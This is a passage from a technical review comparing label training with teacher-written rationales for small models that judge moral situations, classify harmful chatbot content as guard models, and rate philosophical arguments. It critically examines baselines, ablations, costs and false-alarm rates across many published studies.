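It is less clear whether all four steps are necessary, because Liu and colleagues did not remove them one at a time. They do note that using either of the two questions about foundations alone worked better than using both. A developer could probably shorten the questionnaire, and the natural first test would be a version that asks only for the foundations and the verdict.

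### Foundations as the answer

Liu and colleagues also trained students to name the moral foundations behind a rule of thumb such as "It is good to keep in touch with friends". This is easier than judging a reply, because the rule already contains a judgement. Label training works normally here, which makes the comparison more informative. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over the three sizes of training set:

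| Student | Labels | Labels, with definitions | Generic rationales | Structured rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 47.0 | 53.2 | 54.2 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3B | 45.2 | 61.6 | 56.0 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.2 | 53.4 | 52.8 | 64.9 |

Students trained on labels, with a definition of each foundation added to the input, beat those trained on generic rationales in six of the nine comparisons. Generic rationales did better only with 10,000 items, where the students trained on labels and definitions did worse than they had with 5,000. With the full training set, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 68.4% with labels and definitions and 55.8% with generic rationales. Definitions cost almost nothing to add, so a developer should try them before paying for a teacher.

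Structured rationales beat labels with definitions by 18 points on average. They helped most when a rule involved several foundations. With structured rationales for 5,000 items, the smallest student's accuracy fell from 89.0% on rules with one foundation to 80.6% on rules with three. With labels and definitions, it fell from 69.6% to 46.0%.

The largest student gained least, and the smallest was more accurate when trained on 5,000 items (85.1%) than on 23,500 (77.0%). Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra items added few new kinds of situation, and that the same amount of text changes a larger model less. Neither suggestion explains why more data would make the smallest student less accurate. The balance of the data matters too. Care accounts for about 40% of the training items, and verdicts on situations about care were more accurate than those about sanctity, which is much rarer.

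### Short annotations before the verdict

An earlier study with the same first author, *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition*, comes closer to testing whether a named foundation is enough. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, without a teacher, on 10,000 items that each involved a single foundation. One version of the model wrote only the judgement, and the others first wrote a foundation, a rule of thumb or both, then the judgement.

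The study measures text overlap and not accuracy. ROUGE-1, one of its measures, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words the student's answer shares with the reference answer:

| Written before the judgement | Social Chemistry | MIC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .230 | .071 |
| Foundation | .464 | .314 |
| Rule of thumb | .464 | .061 |
| Foundation, then rule of thumb | .463 | .306 |

Naming the foundation first helped on both datasets. A rule of thumb alone helped just as much on Social Chemistry but slightly lowered the score on MIC. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules, which are much longer than the judgements, made training harder. Their explanation is consistent with how a long text reduces the label's share of the loss, but it fits less well with the last row, where the student writes the same rules after a foundation and still does well.

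The MIC scores are also relevant to the suspicious label baseline in the later study. A companion measure, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, is zero in every MIC row, as it would be if the reference judgements were single words. ROUGE-1 would then equal accuracy for any student that answers in one word. If so, the label-trained student was right about 7% of the time and the foundation-first student about 31%, both below chance. Extra words after a correct verdict would also lower the score, so the students' actual accuracy may have been higher. Either way, label training on MIC went wrong in two studies that share several researchers, and in the earlier one an intermediate annotation did not fully fix the problem.

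Liu and colleagues argue that models trained on moral labels may generalise poorly. In Social Chemistry, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both come under the moral foundation of authority, although the sentences have almost nothing in common. A model trained on labels has to treat them alike without being given a reason. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a small text classifier, to assign foundations to rules of thumb, it got nearly every training item right but did much worse on new ones. More training data helped little or not at all, whereas it steadily improved accuracy on new film reviews, where similar words usually carry similar sentiment. A rationale could connect the two authority examples by mentioning a parent's role in both. That is a plausible reason to prefer rationales, but the experiment did not test it, since BERT trained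 only on labels.

### Rationales against a working label baseline

Label training works properly in *ClarityEthic* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which makes the study's smaller gains easier to believe. The student is T5-large, with 770 million parameters, and the teacher is GPT-3.5. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each norm from Moral Stories with its two actions, and it explained why one is moral and the other immoral. They then trained three versions of T5: a classifier, a model that writes rationales, and a model that condenses a rationale into a norm.

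The classifier first judges a new action without any extra text. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set between 0.90 and 0.99 using held-out items, the system keeps that verdict. Otherwise, the other two models write one norm supporting the action and one opposing it. For a woman who stays silent about a crime, these are "It is bad to be a snitch" and "It is good to speak up against crimes." The classifier then judges the action once with each norm, and the system keeps the more confident verdict.

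Sun and colleagues add one more element, called contrastive learning. Let $a$ be a moral action, $a^{+}$ the immoral action under the same norm, and $a^{-}$ a moral action under a different norm. If $g$ is the model's internal representation of the norm it writes for an action, the additional loss is

$$\max\{\lVert g(a)-g(a^{+})\rVert - \lVert g(a)-g(a^{-})\rVert + 0.3,\ 0\}.$$

The loss falls to zero once the two actions under one norm are at least 0.3 closer together than the unrelated pair. Training with this loss teaches the model that returning a lost wallet and keeping it raise the same issue, even though the verdicts differ.

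On Moral Stories, the full system averaged 84.5% over five runs, and T5-large trained on labels alone averaged 80.6%. The difference was statistically significant, although the label-trained model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across runs. Sun and colleagues also used the justice, deontology and virtue items from ETHICS, on which the full system scored 77.2% and RoBERTa-large, the best of four label-trained models, scored 72.7%.

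Ablations help to separate the parts. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Training | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large with generated norms, no teacher rationales | 81.1 | 69.1 |
| First training stage on rationales and norms | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| First stage, then contrastive learning only | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| First stage, then further joint training on rationales and norms | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| Full system | 84.5 | 77.2 |

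On Moral Stories, training on the teacher's rationales in the first stage added only 0.8 points, less than the usual variation between label-trained runs. The generated norms were slightly worse after this stage. Most of the improvement came from the second stage, which reuses the same rationales. Some of that improvement may therefore come from longer training, and the ablations include no label-trained student with an equally long second stage.

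The Moral Stories result looks even weaker beside earlier work. Emelin and colleagues had already reached 84% with a classifier that saw only the actions. The test items may differ, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but two label baselines on this one dataset differ by about as much as the gain Sun and colleagues attribute to their whole system.

ETHICS offers better evidence for rationales. It has no specific norm for each item, so the students got little extra human annotation beyond a one-sentence definition of justice, deontology or virtue. The version without contrastive learning still beat label-trained RoBERTa by 3.3 points. T5's own label-trained score of 68.5% is a misleading baseline because it conflicts with the F1 of 0.54 that Sun and colleagues report for the same student. That F1 is too low for 68.5% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each label. A reasonable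 estimate is a gain of three or four points from the whole two-sided procedure, including its extra computation on difficult items.

### Gains without a label-trained student

Larger teachers and more philosophical rationales might bring larger gains. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) first tested prompts on 12 open models. Asking for reasons before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points over asking for the verdict alone. A prompt that combined a psychological theory of values with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and relationships, raised it by 3.7 points. The best prompt, which raised it by 7.3 points, asked for "first-principles" reasoning, in which the model sets out the basic facts and premises of a case and derives the verdict from them.

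They then had Llama 3.3 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large write rationales, and trained Llama 3.2 3B to reproduce each rationale and its verdict. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}},$$

where the first part is the usual loss on the teacher's text. The second rewards the student for reasoning that agrees in meaning with the teacher's, even if it uses other words.

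The table gives accuracy in per cent under the first-principles prompt, to show how much room there was for improvement. All three tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Dataset | Training items | Student before training | Llama 70B teacher | Mistral 123B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 40,000 | 55.6 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| UniMoral | 882 | 62.9 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
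| ETHICS, deontology | 18,164 | 53.7 | 75.4 | 76.4 |

The task in Value Kaleidoscope is to judge whether a value, such as respect for life, supports or opposes an action, such as putting an injured animal out of its misery. GPT-4 wrote the dataset's labels, and people checked them. UniMoral contains realistic dilemmas with two options. Training improved the student on all three datasets and closed much of the gap with the teachers. First-principles rationales brought the largest gains.

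Chakraborty and colleagues show that a 3-billion-parameter model can learn a moral task from a teacher's rationales, but they did not train the same student on labels alone, so their result does not show that the rationales were necessary. A student that starts at 53.7% on a two-way choice could improve a lot from 18,164 labelled examples alone. Sun and colleagues' label-trained classifiers are smaller and reached about 72% on a mixture of ETHICS items that included deontology. The test sets differ, but 72% is close enough to the teachers' 75 to 76% to make the missing comparison important.

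A distilled student uses no more compute at inference than the same student prompted to reason, but it uses more than a student that answers in one word.

The printed examples of improved reasoning are also poor evidence of how training changed the student's reasoning, however they were produced. Before training, the student discusses an operation in a passage that begins "Removing a tumor from a tumor". Both distilled students repeat that odd opening and more than a hundred words after it exactly, then add a different ending. Separately trained models that sample their words would hardly ever do this.

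### Contexts that change the verdict

A moral judgement often depends on details that the item leaves out. Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, trained a student to supply them. Given an action such as setting a fire, the student writes a context that makes the action more acceptable ("at a BBQ") or less acceptable ("in a field of dry grass") and explains why. One such explanation is that a fire in dry grass is likely to get out of control.

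GPT-3 wrote 212,000 contexts with reasons for 60,000 actions from Social Chemistry. To filter out bad ones, the researchers trained a critic model on crowdworkers' judgements of which contexts had the intended effect. They then trained a student, Flan-T5 with 3 billion parameters, on the 85,000 examples that remained. The student generated new examples and trained on those left after the critic removed poor ones and another filter removed near-duplicates. The researchers repeated this step once, then trained a final student on 578,000 examples.

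Human raters accepted 56% of the teacher's contexts, 54% of the first student's and 71% of the final student's. A small student can therefore surpass its teacher at a narrow task by training on its own filtered output. The critic rated 86% of the final student's contexts acceptable, against 77% of GPT-4's. That comparison favours the student, because the same critic was used to select its training data.

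Filtering helped. Without the critic, the first student trained on 68% more examples, but a smaller share of its contexts, 51%, were acceptable. Variety also helped. When the researchers kept only the most probable context for each action in the first round, the number of distinct, acceptable contexts among ten attempts fell from 5.05 to 2.54.

By contrast, the reasons hardly improved. Raters accepted 91 to 94% of them for every version, including the teacher. The models produced persuasive reasons from the start, but had more difficulty finding a fact that affects the moral judgement. For example, the final student mistakenly added "while in a relationship" to "staying up all night", which doesn't change the morality of staying up. Developers who check their training data by asking people whether the rationales sound reasonable may therefore learn little about the quality of the underlying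 judgement.

Rao and colleagues measured the quality of contexts, not the accuracy of verdicts, and did not train a student on labels alone. Their critic may be the most useful part of their work for rationale training. It judged contexts, so a critic for rationales would need to be trained on human ratings of the reasons themselves. Such a critic could catch some of the bad reasons that a check of the final answer misses.

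### The case for labels

Labels show a student the conventions of a particular group of annotators, which a large model's reasons can't do by themselves. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) compared DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text classifier, with five Claude and GPT models. DeBERTa trained on tweets or Reddit comments labelled for moral foundations, while the large models received only a prompt. The table gives F1 scores. The "other source" columns are for a DeBERTa trained on the other site's posts, and the "best prompted" columns give the highest score among the five large models.

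| Foundation | Tweets: DeBERTa | Tweets: other source | Tweets: best prompted | Reddit: DeBERTa | Reddit: other source | Reddit: best prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | .74 | .60 | .52 | .59 | .50 | .46 |
| Care | .79 | .70 | .67 | .71 | .62 | .62 |
| Fairness | .78 | .63 | .69 | .64 | .56 | .56 |
| Loyalty | .70 | .54 | .43 | .54 | .39 | .40 |
| Sanctity | .67 | .51 | .42 | .44 | .39 | .33 |

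When training and test posts come from the same site, the small classifier scores higher in every case, often by a wide margin. When they come from different sites, its lead shrinks, and it disappears in three of the ten comparisons. Much of what the classifier learned from the labels is therefore specific to the training dataset.

The large models mostly erred by missing foundations that the annotators had marked. On loyalty and sanctity, they missed between 54 and 90% of the positive cases. Part of this may be due to the generous labelling rule, which counts a post as positive if any one annotator saw the foundation in it. The fine-tuned classifier could learn this rule from the data, but a prompted model that looks for clear cases will seem to miss a lot. Better prompts raised F1 by up to 0.078, not enough to close most of the gaps.

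The scores may also slightly overstate DeBERTa's performance. It outputs a probability, so Skórski and Landowska had to choose a threshold above which a post counts as positive. At any given threshold, recall and the rate of missed cases should add up to 1. DeBERTa's don't, so its F1 scores must use a different threshold from its error rates. If the researchers chose the F1 threshold using the test posts, DeBERTa had an advantage over the prompted models, which only answered yes or no.

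A label-trained student that beats a prompted large model would not necessarily beat a rationale-trained student, because both students learn from the same human labels. The comparison does suggest that developers should take labels from people and use the large model only for explanations, since a model that misses most cases of loyalty is a poor source of labels for loyalty.

A more surprising argument for labels is that the student may not need anyone to supply them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, had pretrained models label moral items for themselves. They used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which looks for the set of labels that the model finds most consistent. In outline, the score of a set of labels is

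$$\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other items and labels}) - \text{penalty for contradictions}.$$

The method starts from a few random labels, proposes new labels or changes to old ones, and mostly keeps those that raise the score. Calling scenario A more pleasant than B and B more pleasant than A, for example, would be a contradiction. The search uses no human labels, and the model never writes a rationale.

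For all four models tested, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, self-generated labels matched the human ones on at least 81% of 2,024 items from the collection that Delphi's developers assembled. Three of the four did slightly better after fine-tuning on their own labels than on human ones. On ETHICS, the two kinds of label gave similar results on most tasks. With self-generated labels and no fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65 to 86% on commonsense morality and from about 58 to 80% on deontology and justice, but only from 52 to 60% on utilitarianism.

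The small advantages over human labels could be due to chance in samples of this size. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Alizadeh and colleagues report that the models fine-tuned on human labels started from chat versions, while the self-labelled ones started from the plain pretrained versions. These datasets have also been public for years, and a model pretrained on the items and answers could reproduce them without making any moral judgement. Mistral 7B's accuracy on commonsense morality rose from 67 to 96%, high enough that memorisation is a real possibility.

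If the result holds, pretraining already gives these models most of what they need for uncontroversial verdicts, and fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. Delphi's strong performance with a thousandth of its training data also suggests this. Rationales would then add less on such items, and a developer could get a working classifier without paying for annotators or a teacher model. Utilitarian comparisons, where self-labelling helped least, would be a better place to look for a benefit from rationales.

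Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B v0.3 on MIC, where it reached at most 48.6% with 23,500 human labels. MIC is harder, since it has three verdicts and annotators based them on their own rules. Even so, a model that can label everyday moral cases with hardly any help should be able to learn more than that from so many examples. Repeating the experiment would require only a few new students trained on labels, with a learning rate chosen for one-word targets and a scoring program that reports invalid answers separately.

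## Harmful-content classifiers and automated judges

A guard model is a small classifier that decides whether a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, is harmful. Guard models allow a cleaner comparison of label training and rationale training than the moral datasets do, because several studies hold the student, items and labels fixed, and label training usually works well enough to serve as a baseline. The task is also close to moral judgement, although the verdicts follow a written list of harm categories. One such list has 22 categories, including "Immoral/Unethical", violence, malware and fraud.

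### The NVIDIA comparison

*Safety Through Reasoning*, by Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien of NVIDIA (2025), gives the fullest comparison. Their student was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and their main training set was WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 exchanges between users and chatbots. They gave the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, each exchange with the harm categories and the correct labels, and had it explain why the labels applied, so the rationales were label-conditioned.

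The researchers instructed the teacher not to mention the labels. They then read 100 rationales and found that some mentioned the labels anyway, while others were repetitive or too long. They wrote text-matching rules to catch leaked labels and overthinking, added a check for repeated word sequences, and had a language model judge quality. They regenerated the rationales that failed and repeated the process.

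The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model catches most harmful items without many false alarms. The standard tests are nine public sets of requests and replies. In the custom-policy tests, the prompt contains safety rules that were not in the student's training data.

| Version of the student | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | .774 | .788 |
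| Labels only | .832 | .845 |
| Full rationales | .841 | .878 |
| Full rationales, 5,000 items | .842 | .871 |
| Full rationales, 500 items, 50 passes | .828 | .864 |
| One-sentence rationales | .841 | .854 |
| Dual-mode, answering directly | .847 | .855 |
| Dual-mode, reasoning first | .846 | .868 |

On the nine standard tests, training on labels alone produced most of the improvement over the untrained model, and full rationales raised average F1 by only another .009. That gain came from two tests. Rationales raised F1 from .724 to .793 on OpenAI's moderation set and from .879 to .938 on XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution. On the other seven tests, the label-trained student scored .007 higher on average and led on five.

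Some student models learned from rationales that the teacher had shortened from about 15 sentences to one. They scored no lower on the standard tests than students trained on the full rationales, which would be expected if a few words in a rationale provide most of its benefit.

Sreedhar and colleagues trained the dual-mode student on rationales for a random half of the items and on bare labels for the rest, with a prefix to show which output to give. In multi-task training, every item appears in both forms. When it gave only a label at test time, the dual-mode student scored .015 higher than the label-trained one, although it was trained on rationales for only half the items. This supports the view that rationales are a richer training signal. The gain again comes mainly from OpenAI's moderation set and XSTest, so it may not carry over to other material.

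### Policies the student has not seen

The gain on custom policies, from .845 to .878, is the most promising result for rationales. A guard model that can follow new rules without retraining would help any company whose policies change. Moral classifiers have a similar problem when communities have different norms.

The score combines two collections, DynaGuardrail and CoSApien. DynaGuardrail covers general safety, attempts to hijack a chatbot's instructions, and bans on financial and tax advice. CoSApien has five settings, each with its own rules. These rules can contradict the categories used in training. For example, a game may allow slurs, and a film company may need graphic descriptions.

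Nearly all of the gain comes from CoSApien, where F1 rose from .818 to .882. On DynaGuardrail, the reported averages are .871 with labels and .876 with rationales. However, the label-trained student scored higher on three of the four parts, and the plain average of its four scores is .885, not .871.

Sreedhar and colleagues repeated the main experiments with Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, and the pattern changed:

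| Student | Standard tests: labels | Standard tests: rationales | Custom policies: labels | Custom policies: rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .832 | .841 | .845 | .878 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .807 | .830 | .831 | .834 |

Gemma gained more than Llama on the standard tests but almost nothing on custom policies, where its F1 rose from .818 to .837 on CoSApien and fell from .844 to .830 on DynaGuardrail. Both students improved where new rules could conflict with old ones. This may be because writing about the policy in the prompt makes a student less likely to keep applying the old categories.

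Still, CoSApien is probably a small test. In one of its settings, different students repeatedly get the same few scores (.944, .973 and 1.000), which suggests only a few dozen items. Also, when the researchers sampled Llama's answers four times, its CoSApien score had a standard deviation of .020, about the size of Gemma's whole gain.

It is also unclear whether students need long rationales to handle new policies. Llama did better on them with full rationales than with single sentences (.878 against .854), but Gemma did slightly worse (.834 against .840). The researchers also added dialogues in which a chatbot has instructions about which topics to allow. This raised the one-sentence Llama student from .854 to .876, about as much as the longer rationales did. They did not train a student on labels alone for the same dialogues, so practice with varied rules might be enough without any rationales.

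### How much data rationales save

A student trained on rationales for 5,000 items, about 6% of WildGuardMix, matched one trained on rationales for the full dataset. Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that rationale-trained guard models need far less data than label-trained ones. But neither the paper nor its appendix includes a student trained on labels for 5,000 or 500 items, so the result shows only that rationale training levels off early, and label training may do the same.

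*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) provides some evidence that training on labels can work well with less data. Na trained ModernBERT, a text classifier with 395 million parameters, on labels from a different collection of about 127,000 items. It scored .829 with all the data and .814 with a quarter of it. It still scored .806 after Na corrupted 30% of the labels. A quarter of that collection is about 32,000 items, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on labels works with 5,000.

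The result for 500 items needs more care. In the appendix, the researchers trained students on four random sets of each size and averaged their F1 scores on the standard tests:

| Items with rationales | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 500 | .746 |
| 1,000 | .780 |
| 2,500 | .828 |
| 5,000 | .840 |

With 500 items, these students did worse than the model with no fine-tuning, which scored .774. The much better score of .828 in the main results came from 50 passes over one set of 500 items, whereas the usual number was five. The program updated the model after every 32 items, so the number of updates was

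$$\frac{500 \times 50}{32} \approx \frac{5{,}000 \times 5}{32} \approx 781.$$

When the number of updates was the same, training on ten times as many items raised F1 by only about .01. Much of the steep rise in the table therefore probably comes from longer training rather than more varied examples. For a developer with little data, it is worth trying more passes before paying for more items. We don't know whether this works as well with labels. Training two more students on labels for 500 and 5,000 items, with the same numbers of passes, would largely answer that.

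### GuardReasoner and its label baseline

Larger gains appear in Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*. They had GPT-4o write label-conditioned rationales for 127,544 items from four datasets and trained Llama students of three sizes. The students judged whether a request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The table gives F1 averaged over the three tasks:

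| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, largest dataset only | .743 | .736 | .789 |
| Labels, all four datasets | .747 | .727 | .675 |
| Rationales, all four datasets | .810 | .819 | .833 |
| Rationales, then preference training | .820 | .826 | .840 |

For the preference training in the last row, the researchers sampled several answers per item from the rationale-trained student. When an item had both right and wrong answers, they trained the student to favour a right one over a wrong one, with more weight on items it usually got wrong. This added about .01 or less at every size.

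Training on rationales instead of labels for the same four datasets seems to add between .063 and .159. The largest gain is the least believable, because adding data made the 8-billion-parameter label student much worse, and worse than the 1-billion one. Its F1 for detecting refusals fell from .877 to .566, although students of every size had done well on that task with less data. As in the MIC experiments, something probably went wrong with label training.

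Na ran the missing control at the smallest size, training the same 1-billion-parameter Llama on the GuardReasoner data either to write the rationale and then the verdicts or to write only the verdicts. Over three training runs each, the models averaged .8135 with rationales and .8142 without. Na's label-trained student scored .067 higher than the one in *GuardReasoner*, a difference slightly larger than the gain credited to rationales at that size.

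Learning from rationales may take more training than Na's single pass, which updated only a small share of the parameters. But the released GuardReasoner model, which had three passes and the preference training, scored only .8205 when Na tested it. ModernBERT, trained on labels, did better still with less than a third of the parameters. It was pretrained differently, so its lead is weak evidence about rationales, but it does show that a good guard model doesn't need them.

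A related test covers all three sizes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, started from the finished GuardReasoner models and trained them further, either on labels alone or on more rationales:

| Further training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .817 | .825 | .840 |
| Labels only | .815 | .830 | .830 |
| Rationales | .820 | .828 | .836 |

The two kinds of further training differ by less than .01 at every size, so a student can stop writing rationales with little loss. The table doesn't show that rationales were unnecessary in the first place, because all of these students had already learned from them.

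In the better-controlled comparisons on standard safety tests, the benefit of rationales therefore ranges from nothing in Na's experiment to about .02 for Gemma. One reason may be that the written reasoning seldom changes the verdict. When Na had a reasoning guard model generate new rationales and took the majority verdict, it differed from the original on only 5% of inputs.

### An earlier test on toxic statements

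Zhang and colleagues, whose loss function drops the rationale when the teacher gets an item wrong, had made much the same comparison in 2023. They gained one to two and a half percentage points by questioning the teacher, ChatGPT, in stages. ChatGPT first judged whether a statement was toxic and rated its toxicity. If the rating suggested doubt, the researchers asked again with a narrower definition, such as one of hate speech, chosen to match ChatGPT's reasons. This method added little over ordinary step-by-step rationales, since students trained on those scored within a percentage point of the others on all three datasets.

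The student's size mattered more. On one dataset, rationales added 2.0 points of accuracy for a Flan-T5 model with 3 billion parameters, 0.8 points at 770 million, and 0.3 points, or about three statements out of 940, at 220 million. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger students learn to write better rationales.

In Na's experiments, a T5 model with 220 million parameters did much worse with rationales than with labels, scoring .730 against .800. Zhang and colleagues' tiny student gained slightly from rationales. The order of the output may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues' students gave the answer first, while Na's had to write the rationale first.

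Zhang and colleagues also tested student models on datasets not used in training. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic statement above a random harmless one. Training on rationales raised AUC from .752 to .773 on a set of social media posts and by about .036 on a private Amazon dataset, but left it almost unchanged on a third dataset. These gains are similar in size to those on the datasets the students had trained on.

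### What a verdict costs

The reported lengths make it easy to compare running costs. In the NVIDIA study, full rationales averaged about 300 tokens and one-sentence rationales about 15. Counting the label as one token gives the following figures (the times are for the Llama students on a server with eight GPUs):

| What the student writes | Tokens per verdict | Tokens for a million messages | Time per message |
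|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 million | 0.019 s |
| One sentence, then the label | 16 | 16 million | 0.026 s |
| Full rationale, then the label | 301 | 301 million | 0.051 s |

The full rationale takes 301 times as many output tokens as the label alone but only 2.7 times as long, because every version of the student has to read the policy and the message, and a busy server can generate many rationales at once. Real guard models also write more than one token for a label, because they usually give several verdicts in a fixed format. Liu, Gao and colleagues measured 17 tokens and 14 milliseconds per message for their 8-billion-parameter label student, and 260 tokens and 36 milliseconds for GuardReasoner.

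The difference is larger when the server handles fewer messages at once. With eight messages at a time, Liu, Li and colleagues measured 792 milliseconds per message for GuardReasoner and 64 for Qwen3Guard, a guard model of the same size that writes only labels. A user waiting for a chatbot to answer would notice the longer delay.

Training costs differ less than running costs. In *GuardReasoner*, the 8-billion-parameter student trained on labels took 21 GPU-hours. The one trained on rationales took 25, plus 5 for preference training. The developer also pays once for the teacher's 127,544 rationales. In a service with heavy traffic, writing a rationale for every message will soon cost more than the training and the teacher's rationales combined.

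A developer can train on rationales and still avoid most of the time spent writing them out. The dual-mode student answers directly by default and can give reasons when asked. *REALGUARD* instead gradually replaces the written rationale with hidden states, a method that also helped with arithmetic. The 8-billion-parameter version used fewer than two of these states per message on average. It took 57 milliseconds and scored .849, compared with .840 for GuardReasoner.

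A second, smaller model then writes explanations when a reviewer wants them. An automated evaluator accepted 88% of these explanations, and 84% of those from a version that was given only the messages, without the guard model's hidden states. A model can evidently write a convincing explanation with little information about how the guard model reached its verdict.

### Rare false alarms

A guard model with a high F1 score can still raise too many false alarms for practical use. Most messages to a chatbot are harmless, so even a modest false-alarm rate annoys many users. A company may therefore set the threshold high enough that the model flags at most 1% of harmless messages, then measure how many harmful ones it still catches.

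In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama 3 8B student trained on GuardReasoner's rationales, both with and without reasoning before its answer. At the ordinary threshold, its accuracy was 80.6% with reasoning and 76.9% without. But with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless messages, it caught 13.8% of harmful messages with reasoning and 40.0% without.

The cause is that the student, like the models that grade text, is overconfident after reasoning. It usually puts nearly all its probability on one verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. In one example, an untrained Llama model gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. Raising the threshold can't remove mistakes like that without also removing correct verdicts. Na found a similar gap between models when a reasoning guard model caught 10.1%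 of harmful messages and ModernBERT caught 44.8%.

Chegini and colleagues' result is evidence against reasoning at test time, but not against rationale training, because they did not train a student on labels alone for comparison. Rationale training on GuardReasoner's data raised the share of harmful content that the student caught when answering directly from 31.8% to 40.0%, though training on labels alone might have raised it as much.

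### A judge of philosophical arguments

Ratings without rationales might teach a judge of arguments less than they teach a guard model, because the judge has no equivalent of the guard model's list of harms to work from. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as normative ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique overall and on points such as whether it attacks a central claim and how well the attack succeeds.

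*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach these ratings to Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers measured error by comparing how the model and the experts ranked pairs of critiques. Before training, the error was .108 when the model answered directly and .100 when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three attempts. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, more, lowering its error from .065 to .050 even though it had less room to improve.

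The researchers then trained Qwen on the experts' ratings alone. The experts had written few comments, and writing out full reasoning for every critique would have taken them far longer than rating it. The trained judge gives a digit from 0 to 9, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \log p_\theta(k \mid x), \qquad q_k \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(k-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

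where $\mu$ is the expert's rating on the digit scale and $\sigma$ sets how far the target spreads. If $\sigma$ were 1, for instance, a rating of 7 would put about 40% of the target on 7 and 24% each on 6 and 8. A near miss then costs much less than a wild one, which is sensible because the experts are themselves uncertain.

Three passes over the training items improved the judge on all five data splits and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. Longer training helped further. On one split, the error fell from .111 to .076 after three passes and to .053 after twelve, although the twelve-pass run used only 262 critiques. On Mandarin translations of the same test items, the error fell from .098 to .055 after twelve passes, so the judge had learned more than English wording.

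Much of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, especially ones written by language models. On one split, the untrained judge gave near-perfect ratings to 29% of the model-written critiques that experts considered almost worthless, and to 10% of the equally bad human-written ones. After training, it gave no such ratings to either kind. The gains also persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques.

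The study did not include a student trained on rationales, so it can't show whether rationales would have helped more than ratings. Training on a few hundred expert ratings can halve a judge's error on philosophical material, while having the judge reason before answering lowered the error by only 8%. Opus 4.8 could write rationales for the same critiques at little cost. A developer who tried this would need to check whether the rationales make the judge overrate fluent, empty arguments again, a problem the expert ratings had removed.

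## Generalisation to unfamiliar situations

Once in use, a student model meets situations that are not in its training data. Most moral tests so far give little evidence of how well it will handle them, because the researchers drew training and test items from the same collection, as in the MIC experiments. A harder test uses out-of-distribution items, which come from a different source, topic or rule set than the training items. The argument for rationales is strongest for these items. Many different rules can produce the same verdict, and a rationale eliminates some of them, so the student has a better chance of learning the right one.

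### Many rules fit one verdict

Suppose the training set contains two items, both labelled "Wrong". One is running a blender at 5am in a shared flat, and the other is reading a flatmate's diary. The reasons differ. The blender wakes people up, while reading the diary invades the flatmate's privacy. The table shows what three possible rules imply for these items and for two new situations:

| An act is wrong if... | Blender at 5am | Reading the diary | Blender at 5am, everyone else away | Reading the diary, and she never finds out |
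|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is likely to upset a flatmate | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| the flatmates have not agreed to it | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| it disturbs a flatmate or invades her privacy | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable | Wrong |

All three rules give the correct verdict on the training items, so the labels don't show which one to choose. A rationale for the blender item would mention the people who lose sleep, which suggests that the act is fine in an empty flat. A rationale for the diary item would mention privacy, which matters whether or not the flatmate finds out. Only the third rule is consistent with both rationales.

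In general, let $h$ be a candidate rule, and let $x_i$, $y_i$ and $r_i$ be the situation, label and rationale of item $i$. The rules that survive each kind of training are

$$V_{\text{label}} = \{h : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i\}, \qquad V_{\text{rationale}} = \{h \in V_{\text{label}} : h \text{ supports } r_i \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The second set can't be larger than the first. Training on rationales helps with new situations only if the student uses the same rule to write its reasons and to reach its verdicts, and multi-task training doesn't penalise it for using different rules. Pretraining also included a great deal of text about noise and privacy, so the student is unlikely to start out neutral and may favour the third rule.

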